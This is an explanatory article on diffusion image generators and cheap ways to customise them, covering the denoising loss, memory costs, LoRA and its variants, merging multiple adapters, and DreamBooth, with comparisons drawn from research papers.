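# Low-rank adaptation and other cheap ways to customise diffusion image generators

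## How diffusion image generators work and what fine-tuning changes

A text-to-image generator turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Most of the generators that anyone can download are diffusion models, neural networks that start from random noise and remove it a little at a time until a picture remains. Training adjusts their weights, or parameters, the billions of numbers that determine their behaviour. When a company publishes the weights of a large generator, users can fine-tune this base model by training it further on their own pictures. A handful of photographs can be enough to add a particular dog, person or painter's style, producing a custom model.

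Hobbyists, illustrators and advertisers use custom models, as do people who make fake pictures of others without their consent. Each custom model is a slightly different source of synthetic images, which may reduce the accuracy of detectors, the classifiers that label an image as real or AI-generated. The size of any such effect depends on how customising changes the underlying network.

### One picture, from noise to pixels

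Suppose someone types "a brown dog asleep on a red sofa" into Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open model from 2022. A network called the text encoder converts the prompt into a list of vectors (rows of numbers), roughly one per word. The program fills a small grid with random numbers and passes it, along with the text vectors, to the denoising network, which estimates the noise in the grid. The program subtracts part of that estimate and feeds the slightly cleaner grid back in. After a few dozen rounds, the grid holds a compressed picture of a dog on a sofa, and a decoder network expands it into pixels in a single pass. The same prompt produces a different picture if the starting noise is different.

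Earlier diffusion models denoised pixels directly, which was slow. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) estimated that training the strongest of them took 150 to 1,000 days on a V100, a data-centre graphics card. To reduce this, they first trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder shrinks a picture to a small grid, called the latent, and a decoder rebuilds the picture from it. The diffusion then runs entirely on latents. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the latent of a 512-by-512 picture has 16,384 numbers, compared with 786,432 for the pixels. Nearly all large image and video generators now work this way, according to *Generative Models* (2026). Without this reduction in computation, far fewer people would probably customise models at home.

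The number of rounds has fallen as well. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) used 1,000. *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (Black Forest Labs, 2026), a German company's announcement of a small open model, has timings for 50 rounds with the standard version and 16 with a version trained to use fewer rounds.

Most generators also exaggerate the prompt's pull, with a trick whose name is classifier-free guidance. In each round the program estimates the noise twice, with the prompt and without it, and then moves from the second estimate towards the first and well past it:

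estimate = without + w × (with − without)

At w = 1, this equals the estimate with the prompt. Hugging Face's documentation for another open model, *Ideogram 4*, recommends 48 rounds with the multiplier at 7, dropping to 3 for the final three "polish" rounds.

### The training loss

Training runs the process backwards. The program takes a captioned picture, compresses it to a latent z_0, picks a step t at random between 1 and T, and mixes in noise:

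z_t = √ᾱ_t · z_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here ε is a grid of random numbers from a normal distribution, and ᾱ_t follows a fixed schedule, falling from almost 1 to almost 0 as t rises. In the schedule of Ho and colleagues, where T is 1,000, the picture has a weight of about 0.28 at step 500 and the noise about 0.96. At the last step, the picture's weight is only about 0.006.

The denoising network then has to say what the noise was. The loss, the number that training pushes down, is

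L = E ‖ ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y)) ‖²

where y is the caption, τ is the text encoder, ε_θ is the denoising network and θ stands for its parameters. The double bars with the square mean the sum of squared differences between the true noise and the estimate. E means the average over training pictures, random noise and random steps. The program added the noise itself, so it always has the right answer, and nobody has to label anything beyond writing the captions.

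Ho and colleagues got this loss by removing the weighting factors from a more principled objective. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny photographs, the full objective gave an FID of 13.51 and the simplified loss gave 3.17. FID measures the statistical distance between generated and real images, so lower is better. They attribute the improvement to the simplified loss putting less weight on images with very little noise, so that training can focus on the harder cases.

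Many newer models use a variant called rectified flow. The mix becomes a straight line, z_t = (1 − t) · z_0 + t · ε, with t running from 0 to 1, and the network predicts the direction ε − z_0 instead of the noise alone. *DiTailed* (2026) notes that straight paths need fewer rounds at generation time. The change makes little difference to customising a model, since the loss is still a squared error against a known target.

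### The parts that customisation touches

Most of the parameters that customisation changes are in the denoising network. In Stable Diffusion 1.x, 2.x and XL, this is a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks the grid in stages and then enlarges it again, carrying fine detail across from the first half to the second. Stable Diffusion 3.x and most later models use a transformer, the architecture behind language models, which cuts the grid into patches and treats each one as a token. *Redirecting the Flow* (2026) attributes the switch mainly to how well transformers scale and capture relations between distant parts of a picture.

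Words reach the picture through attention layers. In a U-Net these are cross-attention layers, which Rombach and colleagues define as

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Each position in the grid yields a query (a row of Q). Each word vector yields a key and a value (rows of K and V), and d is the length of a key. The softmax turns the match between a query and all the keys into weights that add up to 1, and the position receives the weighted sum of the values. In the example picture, positions in the lower half would put much of their weight on "red" and "sofa", and positions in the middle on "dog". Three learned matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, produce the queries, keys and values. They are obvious targets for customisation because they govern how a word affects a region of the image. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps the base model frozen and usually trains a small add-on to these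 matrices.

Many newer transformers have no separate channel for text and instead pass text and image tokens through the same attention layers. *What Concepts Lie Within?* (2026) points out that this ties meaning and rendering more tightly together, which makes techniques built for U-Nets less effective. Ideogram 4 is an extreme case that joins text and image into one sequence and runs them through the same 34 layers, according to its model card, which Unsloth has republished as *Ideogram 4*.

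The text encoder is usually a network that was trained for another purpose. Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions. Stable Diffusion 3 and the first FLUX models add T5, a text-only model from Google, while Qwen-Image and Ideogram 4 use models that process both text and images. How much the encoder matters seems to depend on the denoising network it is paired with. *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (2026) reports how often pictures were no worse when the normal text vectors were replaced with ones that carry no context from the surrounding words. The rate was 0.2% for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 4% for Stable Diffusion XL. In a more controlled comparison, which used the same T5 encoder with both architectures, the rate was 67.56% for a transformer and 26.27% for a U-Net. If that holds generally, newer denoising networks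 do a good deal of the language processing themselves, and retraining only the text encoder should achieve less with them than with older ones.

### Why a prompt cannot specify one particular dog

A prompt can produce an image of the Eiffel Tower because the training data included many pictures of it with its name in the caption. The data has no such collection for an ordinary pet, so typing a dog's name doesn't help, and a careful description ("brown terrier, one torn ear, white left forepaw") only narrows the possibilities to the thousands of dogs that fit it.

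*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that a network with the lowest possible loss outputs the average of all the noise that could have produced its input. If the network is also given a caption, it averages only over cases where the picture fits the caption. Early in generation, the grid is almost pure noise, so the network has little but the caption to go on. If the prompt describes a brown dog, the network's estimate is a blend of every brown dog that matches the description, and the random starting noise determines which dog appears in the final image. No prompt can specify one particular dog, because training never linked any words to that animal.

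Fine-tuning links a label to the dog. The owner adds photographs of the dog, each with a caption containing the label, and training continues with the same loss. At first the network's estimates lean towards a generic terrier, and the squared error is large around the torn ear. Backpropagation calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter that error, and the optimiser adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. After enough of these steps, the label steers the denoising towards this dog. A few photographs are presumably enough because the base model can already generate fur, sofas and lamplight from its original training, and lacks only the details of this dog.

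Some systems also accept a picture as part of the input. Krea, the company behind the open model Krea 2, built a feature that borrows the style of a reference image "when words are insufficient" (Lee, 2026, *Krea 2 Technical Report*). This feature changes the model's input but does not change its weights.

### What fills the memory

Full fine-tuning updates every parameter of the denoising network, and the output is a new checkpoint, a complete set of weights as large as the original. The obstacle at home is usually VRAM, the memory on the graphics card. Generating a picture needs the weights and some working space. Training needs, for every parameter,

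- the weight itself,
- its gradient, the number that tells the optimiser which way and how strongly to change the weight,
- two running averages that Adam, the most common family of optimisers, keeps to smooth out its steps: one of recent gradients and one of their squares.

Training therefore stores four numbers per parameter where generation needs one. At two bytes per number, a billion parameters take 2 GB to run and 8 GB to train. Both figures double at four bytes, the more cautious setting. For FLUX 3 Image Klein, whose weights occupy 11.2 GB at two bytes each, the four sets come to about 45 GB. Training also needs memory for the activations, the intermediate results that backpropagation uses again. They grow with the resolution and the number of pictures per step. A trainer can discard some of them and recompute them later, which saves memory but takes longer. The text encoder and the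 image encoder don't have to stay in memory if they are frozen, since they can process the training set once beforehand.

Training keeps gradients and averages only for the parameters it changes. A method that trains one parameter in a hundred therefore avoids almost all of the extra memory they would take up, which is the main reason it needs fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning.

### Open weights and hosted access

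Fine-tuning requires the model's weights. Google's Nano Banana and OpenAI's GPT Image models run on their companies' servers, so a user can send a prompt and receive a picture but can change only the settings the company exposes. Black Forest Labs' *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026) describes a similar service, launched on 3 December 2026 at 1.5 cents for a one-megapixel image in its fast mode and 3 cents in its better one. As an option between fully closed and fully open models, the company will also license weights to businesses that want to fine-tune on their own data, with help from its engineers.

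When a model has open weights, anyone can download its parameters, run them on their own machine and alter them. The publisher sees neither the prompts nor the pictures and cannot recall the copies. The training data often stays private, however, and the licence can still restrict use. The Decoder's *Ideogram 4.0 drops as an open-weight model with native 2K resolution* reports that users may run and fine-tune the model on their own hardware but must pay for commercial use. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, releases Qwen-Image-2.1-Turbo under a research licence. Such terms are legally binding, but they do not physically stop anyone from training the models. Ideogram also makes users accept its terms before downloading the files, but Unsloth has published an unmodified copy without that requirement, under the same licence.

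The main open image models in late 2026 range from under 6 billion to 80 billion parameters. Black Forest Labs gives the sizes of Qwen-Image 2.1, Krea 2 and its own two klein models. *Nvidia Releases Its First Image-Generating AI Model* (Faisal, 2026) gives the size of Nvidia's model, and Ideogram's model card gives the rest.

| Model | Publisher | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX 3 Image Klein | Black Forest Labs | 5.6 billion |
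| Qwen-Image 2.1 | Alibaba | 7 billion |
| FLUX.2 [klein] 9B | Black Forest Labs | 9 billion |
| Ideogram 4 | Ideogram | 9.3 billion |
| Krea 2 | Krea | 12.9 billion |
| Qwen-Image | Alibaba | 20 billion |
| Nemotron-Labs-Image | Nvidia | 30 billion |
| FLUX.2 [dev] | Black Forest Labs | 32 billion |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | Tencent | 80 billion |

Unlike the others, Nvidia's model builds a picture token by token, as a language model builds a sentence, so the denoising loss does not apply to it. HunyuanImage 3.0 is a mixture of experts, so only part of the network runs for any one input. The Black Forest Labs figures exclude the text encoder, which can be nearly as big as the generator. Ideogram 4, for example, uses Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which has about 8 billion parameters.

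Older, smaller models still matter for customisation, including Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose U-Net has about 0.9 billion parameters, and Stable Diffusion XL, whose U-Net has about 2.6 billion. Models grew for several years after those two, but the newest releases in 2026 are smaller again. Martindale (2026) reports in *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana* that Alibaba went from 20 billion parameters in Qwen-Image to 7 billion in Qwen-Image 2.1, which produces a picture in under 30 seconds on an RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020. FLUX 3 Image Klein is the smallest model in the table and outranked Qwen-Image 2.1 and Krea 2 at text-to-image generation in its maker's tests. It launched with LoRA training tools and a version made specifically for fine-tuning.

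## Low-rank adaptation

Most of the custom image models on public repositories are LoRA adapters, according to *Not All Layers Are Created Equal* (Shenaj, Errica and Carta, 2026). *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed the method before Stable Diffusion was released, as a way to adapt very large language models without storing a full copy for every task. People began using it with image generators in late 2022, with almost no change to the mathematics.

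### The two thin matrices

A layer of a neural network multiplies its input, a list of numbers x, by a weight matrix W_0. Full fine-tuning replaces W_0 with W_0 + ΔW, where ΔW is a grid of changes as large as W_0 itself. LoRA keeps W_0 frozen and writes the change as the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer's output becomes

h = W_0 x + (α/r) · B A x

Here r is the rank and α is a constant that sets the size of the update. If W_0 is a 1,280 × 1,280 matrix, A is r × 1,280 and B is 1,280 × r. A condenses the input to r numbers, and B expands them into a full-length output. An adapter of rank 8 can therefore respond to only eight directions in its input and change the output along only eight directions. As *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) points out, the adapter does not respond to an input at right angles to all of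 its input directions.

The deepest attention layers in Stable Diffusion 1.5's U-Net use vectors of 1,280 numbers, and a 1,280 by 1,280 matrix has 1,638,400 entries. At rank 8, A and B have 10,240 entries each, or 20,480 together, which is 80 times fewer. The reduction shrinks as the rank grows. Rank 64 needs 163,840 entries, ten times fewer than the full matrix, and at rank 640 A and B together have as many entries as the matrix they modify.

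Hu and colleagues fill A with random numbers and B with zeros. The product BA is then zero, so the adapted model starts out identical to the base model. It would not work to start both matrices at zero. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, the gradients for the two matrices are

for B: (α/r) · g (A x)ᵀ

for A: (α/r) · Bᵀ g xᵀ

When B starts at zero, the gradient for A is also zero, so the first step changes only B. Later steps change both. If A also started at zero, both gradients would be zero and the adapter would never learn. Learning speeds up as B grows, because changes to A have little influence while B is small.

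The factor α/r keeps the rank from changing the speed of training. Hu and colleagues set α to the first rank they tried and did not tune it. *LoRA Without Regret*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in 2025, explains why the scaling works. BA is a sum of r pieces, each made from one column of B and one row of A, and the first training step changes every piece by the same amount on average. Without the division by r, a rank-64 adapter would initially move the weights eight times as far as a rank-8 one. Dividing by r turns the sum into an average. In the company's experiments on language models, the early learning curves for different ranks were so close that the researchers suspected a bug.

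Some papers raise α with the rank instead of keeping it constant. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) passes on advice to set α to 2r, because with a constant α a high-rank adapter may end up using only a few of its directions. *One Image Is Enough* (2026), a method for customising video generators, sets α equal to r, which makes the factor 1. With either choice, raising the rank also makes the adapter learn faster, which complicates comparisons between ranks.

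After training, a program can multiply B by A, scale the result and add it to W_0. The sum has the same shape as W_0, so the merged network needs exactly as much computation per picture as the base model. Earlier adapter methods inserted extra layers, which Hu and colleagues found slowed GPT-2 medium, a small language model, by 21% to 30% when it handled one input at a time. Subtracting the scaled product restores the base model, so another adapter can then be merged. A server can instead keep many unmerged adapters in memory with a single copy of the base model.

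### Why so small an update can work

Hu and colleagues drew on earlier work showing that a pretrained language model can learn a new task even when training can only change its weights within a small random subspace. They conjectured that the weight change needed for a new task has a low "intrinsic rank". The intuition is that adaptation mainly strengthens abilities that a large model already has.

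"LoRA: Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models" compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on several language models. The benchmarks include GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests; E2E, in which a model writes short descriptions from structured data; and WikiSQL, in which it turns questions into database queries.

| Model | Test | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Parameters LoRA trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
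| RoBERTa base | GLUE average | 86.4 | 87.2 | 0.3 million of 125 million |
| DeBERTa XXL | GLUE average | 91.1 | 91.3 | 4.7 million of 1.5 billion |
| GPT-2 medium | E2E (BLEU score) | 68.2 | 70.4 | 0.35 million of 355 million |
| GPT-3 | WikiSQL accuracy | 73.8 | 74.0 | 37.7 million of 175 billion |

The GPT-3 gap is smaller than the normal variation between runs, which is about half a point. For the three smaller models, the full fine-tuning scores come from earlier papers, so the same researchers did not always produce both columns. These results are more fairly described as a draw than a win for LoRA, but a draw was enough because LoRA's files are so much smaller. With rank 4 on the query and value matrices, the file for an adapted GPT-3 shrank from 350 GB to 35 MB. A hundred adapted versions would take up about 354 GB in total, including the base model, instead of 35 TB.

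Hu and colleagues also tested how much the rank matters. On WikiSQL, adapting GPT-3's query and value matrices gave 73.4% accuracy at rank 1 and 73.5% at rank 64. When they compared a rank-8 adapter with a rank-64 one, the strongest direction each had learned was largely the same but the weaker ones mostly differed, which suggested that much of the extra rank was noise. They wrote, however, that if the new task were in a language absent from the original training, retraining the whole model could certainly beat a small rank.

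Some independent evidence supports the idea that training favours low-rank changes. A matrix's singular values measure how strongly it acts along each of its independent directions, and a matrix of rank r has only r nonzero singular values. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation* (Balzano, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents plots for four kinds of network, including an image-recognition transformer, in which training changes only a small share of the singular values. However, the mathematical theory covers almost only linear networks, which are not used to generate images.

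Direct measurements of fine-tuned language models give less support to the hypothesis. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by Biderman and colleagues, in which the update from full fine-tuning needed 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter to account for 90% of its variance. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, also found that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different singular-value structure. So full fine-tuning doesn't seem to produce a low-rank update on its own. But LoRA requires only that at least one of the many updates that would work has low rank.

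### Where full fine-tuning still wins

Thinking Machines ran the most careful comparison of LoRA and full fine-tuning, on Llama 3 and Qwen3 language models with ranks from 1 to 512. They searched for the best learning rate in every condition. LoRA's best rate was consistently about ten times that of full fine-tuning, so using the same rate for both would put one at a disadvantage.

On small and medium-sized datasets, LoRA learned as much from each example as full fine-tuning did and ended at the same loss. On larger datasets, it matched full fine-tuning at first and then did worse, sooner at lower ranks. Averaging each step over many examples hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and a higher rank did not help. The choice of layers mattered more than the number of parameters. Adapting only the attention matrices at rank 256 did worse than adapting only the feed-forward layers (the other main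 part of a transformer block) at rank 128, although both had nearly the same number of parameters.

Older results mostly fit this picture. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* cites LoRA trailing full fine-tuning by an average of 1.96 points across more than 100 tasks on one small language model. The gap was wider on code and mathematics. With Llama 2, adapters of rank 16 and 64 trailed full fine-tuning, and rank 256 caught up only when the training data consisted of instructions and answers. Another study found that adapters on two attention matrices fell short on a 7-billion-parameter model, while adapters on every linear layer matched full fine-tuning. Some reports of parity are also weak because the best checkpoint was picked on the same data used to report the score.

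Tastan et al. suggest in *LoFT* that part of the remaining gap comes from the optimiser. Their variant makes Adam's running averages behave as they would under full fine-tuning, projected into the low-rank space, which narrows the gap substantially. If they are right, the low rank itself accounts for less of the gap than it appears to in raw comparisons.

There is less evidence on image networks. *LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers* (2026) compared full fine-tuning with LoRA on networks that analyse images. On the larger network, which has 300 million parameters, full fine-tuning scored 0.698 and LoRA 0.679. The uncertainty on that difference was about three times the difference. Rank 4, which trains 0.26% of the weights, did as well as rank 64. The study used three runs per condition, which is enough to rule out a large gap but could easily miss a moderate one.

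The conditions that hurt LoRA are rare when someone customises an image generator at home, because the training set is tiny. Twenty pictures at 512 by 512 pixels come to 327,680 latent numbers, which is exactly the number of parameters in sixteen rank-8 updates of the size worked out above. An adapter usually covers far more than sixteen matrices, although many of them are smaller. This comparison is only a rough guide, because the number of values doesn't measure how much information they contain, but a shortage of parameters is unlikely to be the main problem for an adapter that has to learn one dog.

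### From language models to Stable Diffusion

The developer Simo Ryu applied LoRA to Stable Diffusion in late 2022, within months of the model's release. People were already fine-tuning the full model, but this produced checkpoints of several gigabytes that were awkward to share and collect. Ryu's adapters took up between 1 and 6 MB. Adapting the method required no new theory, because the U-Net's attention layers multiply their inputs by matrices, as a language model's do. Ryu's code could also adapt the text encoder, merge an adapter into a checkpoint and blend two adapters into one.

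Early adapters changed only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt influences the image (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2024, *Block-wise LoRA*). Users soon extended them to the rest of the U-Net, much of which consists of convolutions that slide a small filter over the grid. LoRA splits each convolution into two. The first applies the filter but outputs only r channels, and the second, a 1-by-1 convolution, expands those to the full number. This extension is called LoCon.

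Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating Text-To-Image Customization*, tested how the choice of layers to train affects results on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Training only the attention layers made pictures noticeably less faithful to the subject but improved prompt-following and variety. In one example, an attention-only adapter failed to learn a character's uniform. Adding the feed-forward layers helped, while adding the convolutions made no clear difference on their measures, though they suspected the measures were too coarse to detect one.

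Diffusion transformers have no convolutional blocks, and the adapted layers are much the same as in a language model. *One Image Is Enough* adapts the query, key, value and output matrices and both feed-forward layers in every block of a 14-billion-parameter video model. At rank 128, the adapter has about 0.61 billion trainable parameters, which is only 4% of the model but about two-thirds the size of Stable Diffusion 1.5's whole U-Net. A second adapter in the same system also covers the modulation layers, which rescale each block's signals according to the noise level.

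To compare LoRA with full fine-tuning on image generators, Yeh and colleagues trained 234 checkpoints on 1,706 pictures of characters, scenes, toys and styles, and generated 14,900 images from each checkpoint. They ranked the methods from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), entering full fine-tuning twice at different learning rates.

| | Fidelity to the subject | Following the prompt | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
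| LoRA | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| LoHa | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| LoKr | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Full fine-tuning, higher rate | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Full fine-tuning, lower rate | 1 | 5 | 5 |

LoHa and LoKr are relatives of LoRA that use different formulas. In the last two rows of the table, a fivefold change in learning rate moved full fine-tuning from best to worst on fidelity and from worst to best on variety. Much of the apparent difference between methods may therefore come from how strongly each was trained. Yeh and colleagues call the ranking tentative and report exceptions throughout.

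In a newer comparison, *Diffu-LoRA*, Li and Zhu (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 12 subjects, such as a teapot, a dog and a sneaker. They scored the results with DINO, an image-recognition network used to measure how closely a generated picture resembles the photographs. LoRA on all the linear layers beat full fine-tuning on 10 of the 12 subjects. But they list a single starting learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁴, which is 100 times the higher of the two rates that Yeh and colleagues used for full fine-tuning. If they used it for both methods, it probably made full fine-tuning perform much worse. Together, the two studies do not establish a consistent quality penalty for LoRA when the task is to learn one subject or style.

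### What the rank changes

Rank visibly affects images, more than Hu and colleagues' language results would suggest. Shenaj and colleagues trained adapters for Stable Diffusion XL on 29 subjects at ranks from 8 to 512, and generated 50 images for each. At ranks 8 and 64, a yellow clock and a backpack often came out in the wrong colour. At rank 512 the subject was stable and recognisable, but the images started to miss parts of the prompt, such as the requested background. Averaged over all subjects, images made at higher ranks resembled the subject more closely but matched the prompt less well.

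Rank 64 is the usual default in research. In this test it was a reasonable compromise, but it was not the best choice for any subject on any measure. File size rises with rank, and the rank-512 adapters took up 2.8 GB, more than a whole copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at two bytes per number.

The arithmetic above makes it doubtful that a small adapter lacks room for the details of the clock. The amount of training may explain the results instead. Shenaj and colleagues trained plain LoRA for 1,000 steps at one learning rate whatever the rank. Yeh and colleagues found that if α rises in proportion to the rank, raising the rank has roughly the same effect as raising the learning rate or training for longer. A low-rank adapter with the wrong colours may therefore have trained too little, and a rank-512 adapter that ignores the background may have trained too much. Separating the effect of capacity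 from that of training would require a search for the best learning rate at every rank, as Thinking Machines did for language models.

### Variants of the formula

Dozens of variants exist. Most of those for image generators change either the form of the update or the rank that each layer receives.

| Method | Update to W_0 | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | B A | |
| LoHa | (B_1 A_1) ⊙ (B_2 A_2) | Multiplies two low-rank products entry by entry |
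| LoKr | C ⊗ (B A) | Builds the update from scaled copies of one block |
| Block-wise LoRA | B A in some blocks, nothing in others | Sets the rank to zero where the update does harm |
| LoRA² | B Λ A | Learns a rank for each layer |
| Diffu-LoRA | U diag(g) V | Learns which components to keep |

LoHa and LoKr come from LyCORIS, an open-source library by Yeh and colleagues, which also includes LoCon. Both are designed to allow a higher rank without adding parameters. LoHa trains two pairs of thin matrices, multiplies out each pair and then multiplies the two results entry by entry. For the 1,280-by-1,280 matrix, two pairs of rank 4 have 20,480 parameters, the same as plain LoRA at rank 8, but the update can have a rank of up to 16.

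LoKr builds the update from a small matrix C by replacing each entry with a copy of a larger block, multiplied by that entry. With the library's default setting, C is 8 by 8 and the block is 160 by 160 for the same weight matrix. The update has 25,664 parameters in total, yet it can reach the full rank of 1,280. However, all 64 regions of the update have the same pattern and differ only in strength. Users can also factor the block into B and A, which makes the file smaller still.

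Yeh and colleagues concluded that the rank of the update does not reliably predict how well a method works. If rank limited quality, LoKr should beat LoHa and LoHa should beat LoRA. In their ranking, LoKr came out ahead on fidelity, but LoHa came out behind plain LoRA. They also concluded that LoHa suits simple training sets with several concepts, while LoKr suits a single complex concept.

Block-wise LoRA keeps the LoRA formula but applies it to only some parts of the U-Net. Li and colleagues divided the U-Net of Stable Diffusion 1.4 into nine blocks, trained a style adapter on different subsets of them, and combined each version with an ordinary adapter for a character. When the style adapter covered only the outermost blocks, the pictures kept both the character and the style. With only the middle blocks they kept the character but not the style, and with only the innermost blocks they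 kept neither. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it consists of example pictures with no scores. *CRAFT-LoRA* (2026) uses the same idea, training content and style adapters on separate sets of U-Net layers from the start, at rank 16, so that the two never modify the same matrix.

Two methods from 2026 choose the ranks automatically. LoRA², by Shenaj and colleagues, inserts a diagonal matrix Λ between B and A. Its entries shrink from first to last at a rate set by one learned number per layer, and the method cuts off the tail once the remaining entries are small, so a layer's rank can rise or fall during training. Many layers fell to rank 1, while others, more often in cross-attention, rose to 512. The resulting adapters averaged 0.40 GB and matched the 2.8 GB rank-512 adapters on resemblance to the subject. Without a penalty on rank, the loss rewards only resemblance and the files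 grow to 2.7 GB.

Diffu-LoRA gives every component a gate, a number that can shrink the component towards zero. Li and Zhu fit the thin matrices on one part of the training material and adjust the gates on the other, so a component that only memorises a photograph gets a low gate. They start with 192 components per transformer block and remove the weakest in stages until 96 remain. The resulting images matched prompts slightly better than plain LoRA's on all 12 subjects and usually resembled the subject at least as closely. Both of these methods have been tried only on U-Nets, from Stable Diffusion 1.5, XL or a slimmed-down variant. Nobody knows yet whether the same pattern of ranks would help in a transformer such as FLUX.

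### Strength, and several adapters at once

Because the adapter is a separate term in a sum, a user can scale it when generating:

W = W_0 + λ · ΔW

At λ = 0 the result is the base model, and at λ = 1 it is the adapter as trained, with the α/r factor already included in ΔW. Most image programs offer λ as a strength slider. Users turn it down when an over-trained adapter puts its subject in every picture, and raise it slightly above 1 when the effect is too faint. The weights change in proportion to λ, but the picture may not, because the network is not linear. Some papers, including *LoRAShield* (2025), also call this setting α, though it is different from the α in α/r.

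Yeh and colleagues point out that an adapter's ΔW can be added to base weights W_0 other than those it was trained on, for instance those of a fine-tuned checkpoint descended from the same original model. The matrices must have the same shapes, so a Stable Diffusion 1.5 adapter will not load into FLUX.

Several adapters can go into the sum together:

W = W_0 + λ_1 · ΔW_1 + λ_2 · ΔW_2 + …

A user might load one adapter for a drawing style and another for a kind of lighting. Adapters can also speed up image generation. *Efficient Diffusion Models* (2025) describes LCM-LoRA, an adapter that cuts the number of denoising steps from dozens to about four. Combining it with a style adapter makes generating images in that style faster, with no further training.

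However, combining adapters often makes faces blend, a style leak onto the wrong object, or one subject crowd out another. This happens because the adapters' effects are added together. For an input x, the layer's output shifts by λ_1 ΔW_1 x + λ_2 ΔW_2 x. If x has no component in the directions that ΔW_2 acts on, the second term is zero and the first adapter works as it did alone. If both terms are nonzero, both adapters shift the output, although they were trained separately.

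Separately trained adapters share more directions than chance would predict. *LILAC* (Lupaşcu, Ripa and colleagues, 2026) measured the overlap between adapters for different people on a scale from 0 (no shared directions) to 1. The average was 0.106, compared with 0.020 for random adapters of the same size, which rarely collide because a space of 1,280 dimensions has plenty of room. A likely cause of the extra overlap is that the adapters start from the same base model and learn the same kind of thing, so training pushes them along similar paths. *NP-LoRA* (2025) adds that a few dominant directions account for much of each adapter's effect and are particularly sensitive to interference. Even a modest average overlap can therefore do a lot of damage if it falls in those directions.

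Overlap is not always bad, though. *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging* (2025) found that simply adding the adapters gave substantially better-looking images than methods that kept their directions apart. This result concerns image quality, so it doesn't rule out errors such as giving two people the same face. It does suggest that interference is less of a problem when mixing a style with some lighting than when putting two particular people in one scene.

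Some remedies are applied during training. Custom Diffusion trains all the concepts together, which requires everybody's pictures in one place. Orthogonal Adaptation gives each adapter its own fixed set of directions, so that adapters from different people add up with little interference. But *SeqLoRA* (2026) notes that fixing the directions in advance limits how faithfully each adapter can learn its subject. A 1,280-dimensional layer also has room for only 160 fully separate adapters of rank 8, or 20 of rank 64. Neither approach helps with adapters that people have already trained and uploaded.

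For existing adapters, the problem has to be fixed when they are merged. ZipLoRA learns scaling coefficients that make the columns of a subject adapter and a style adapter nearly orthogonal before adding them. K-LoRA needs no training and picks the largest entries from each adapter in every attention layer. NP-LoRA changes what the adapters contribute along the directions they share. Mix-of-Show optimises a merged model to preserve every subject, and has to repeat the optimisation for each new combination. *AutoLoRA* (2025) argues that methods like these typically handle a small, fixed set of adapters, so they don't suit users who choose different ones for every prompt.

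Another option is never to merge the adapters. LoRA-Switch, which *DyME* (2025) describes, keeps them separate and activates them in turn over the denoising rounds. Lupaşcu and colleagues, at Adobe, go further and give each subject its own generation pass, with only that subject's adapter active. One version starts from a scene with placeholder figures and replaces them one at a time, keeping the rest of the picture fixed as context. The adapters can't interfere in the weights because no two are active together. With Qwen's open image models, face-recognition software detected the intended identity at a rate of 0.861 on a standard test of such combinations. Because each subject needs a full pass, a scene with five people takes about five times as long as a picture of one. On models that cannot generate transparent layers, compressing the picture again at each pass also loses a little detail.

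## DreamBooth and textual inversion

DreamBooth and LoRA do different jobs, though people often talk about them as alternatives. DreamBooth is a training recipe that uses chosen pictures, captions and a loss to tie a particular subject to a word. LoRA is a compact way of storing the change in the weights. A DreamBooth run can update the whole network and produce a new checkpoint, or it can train only the thin matrices of a LoRA adapter. The combination is now so common that the name "DreamBooth" no longer shows whether a researcher trained the full network or an adapter. *APT* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses the name for a baseline that trains a rank-32 adapter, whereas *DreamBench++* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2024) lists "DreamBooth" and "DreamBooth LoRA" as two methods.

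Textual inversion and Custom Diffusion, also from 2022, train much less of the model than DreamBooth does. All three methods minimise the ordinary denoising loss on a few pictures.

### A label for one dog

In *DreamBooth*, Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022) caption three to five photographs of a subject with the same phrase, "a [identifier] [class noun]", such as "a [V] dog", where [V] is the identifier. After training, a prompt such as "a [V] dog on the beach" produces an image of that dog in a new place.

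The class noun lets training draw on what the base model has already learned about the class. Photographs of a dog's face don't show its back, but the base model was trained on many images of dogs from behind. Ruiz and colleagues tested the noun's effect on five subjects with Imagen, a Google generator whose weights are not public. Similarity to the photographs, measured with DINO, was 0.744 with the correct noun, 0.454 with a wrong one and 0.303 with none. When they labelled a backpack as a "can", some of the generated backpacks were cylindrical.

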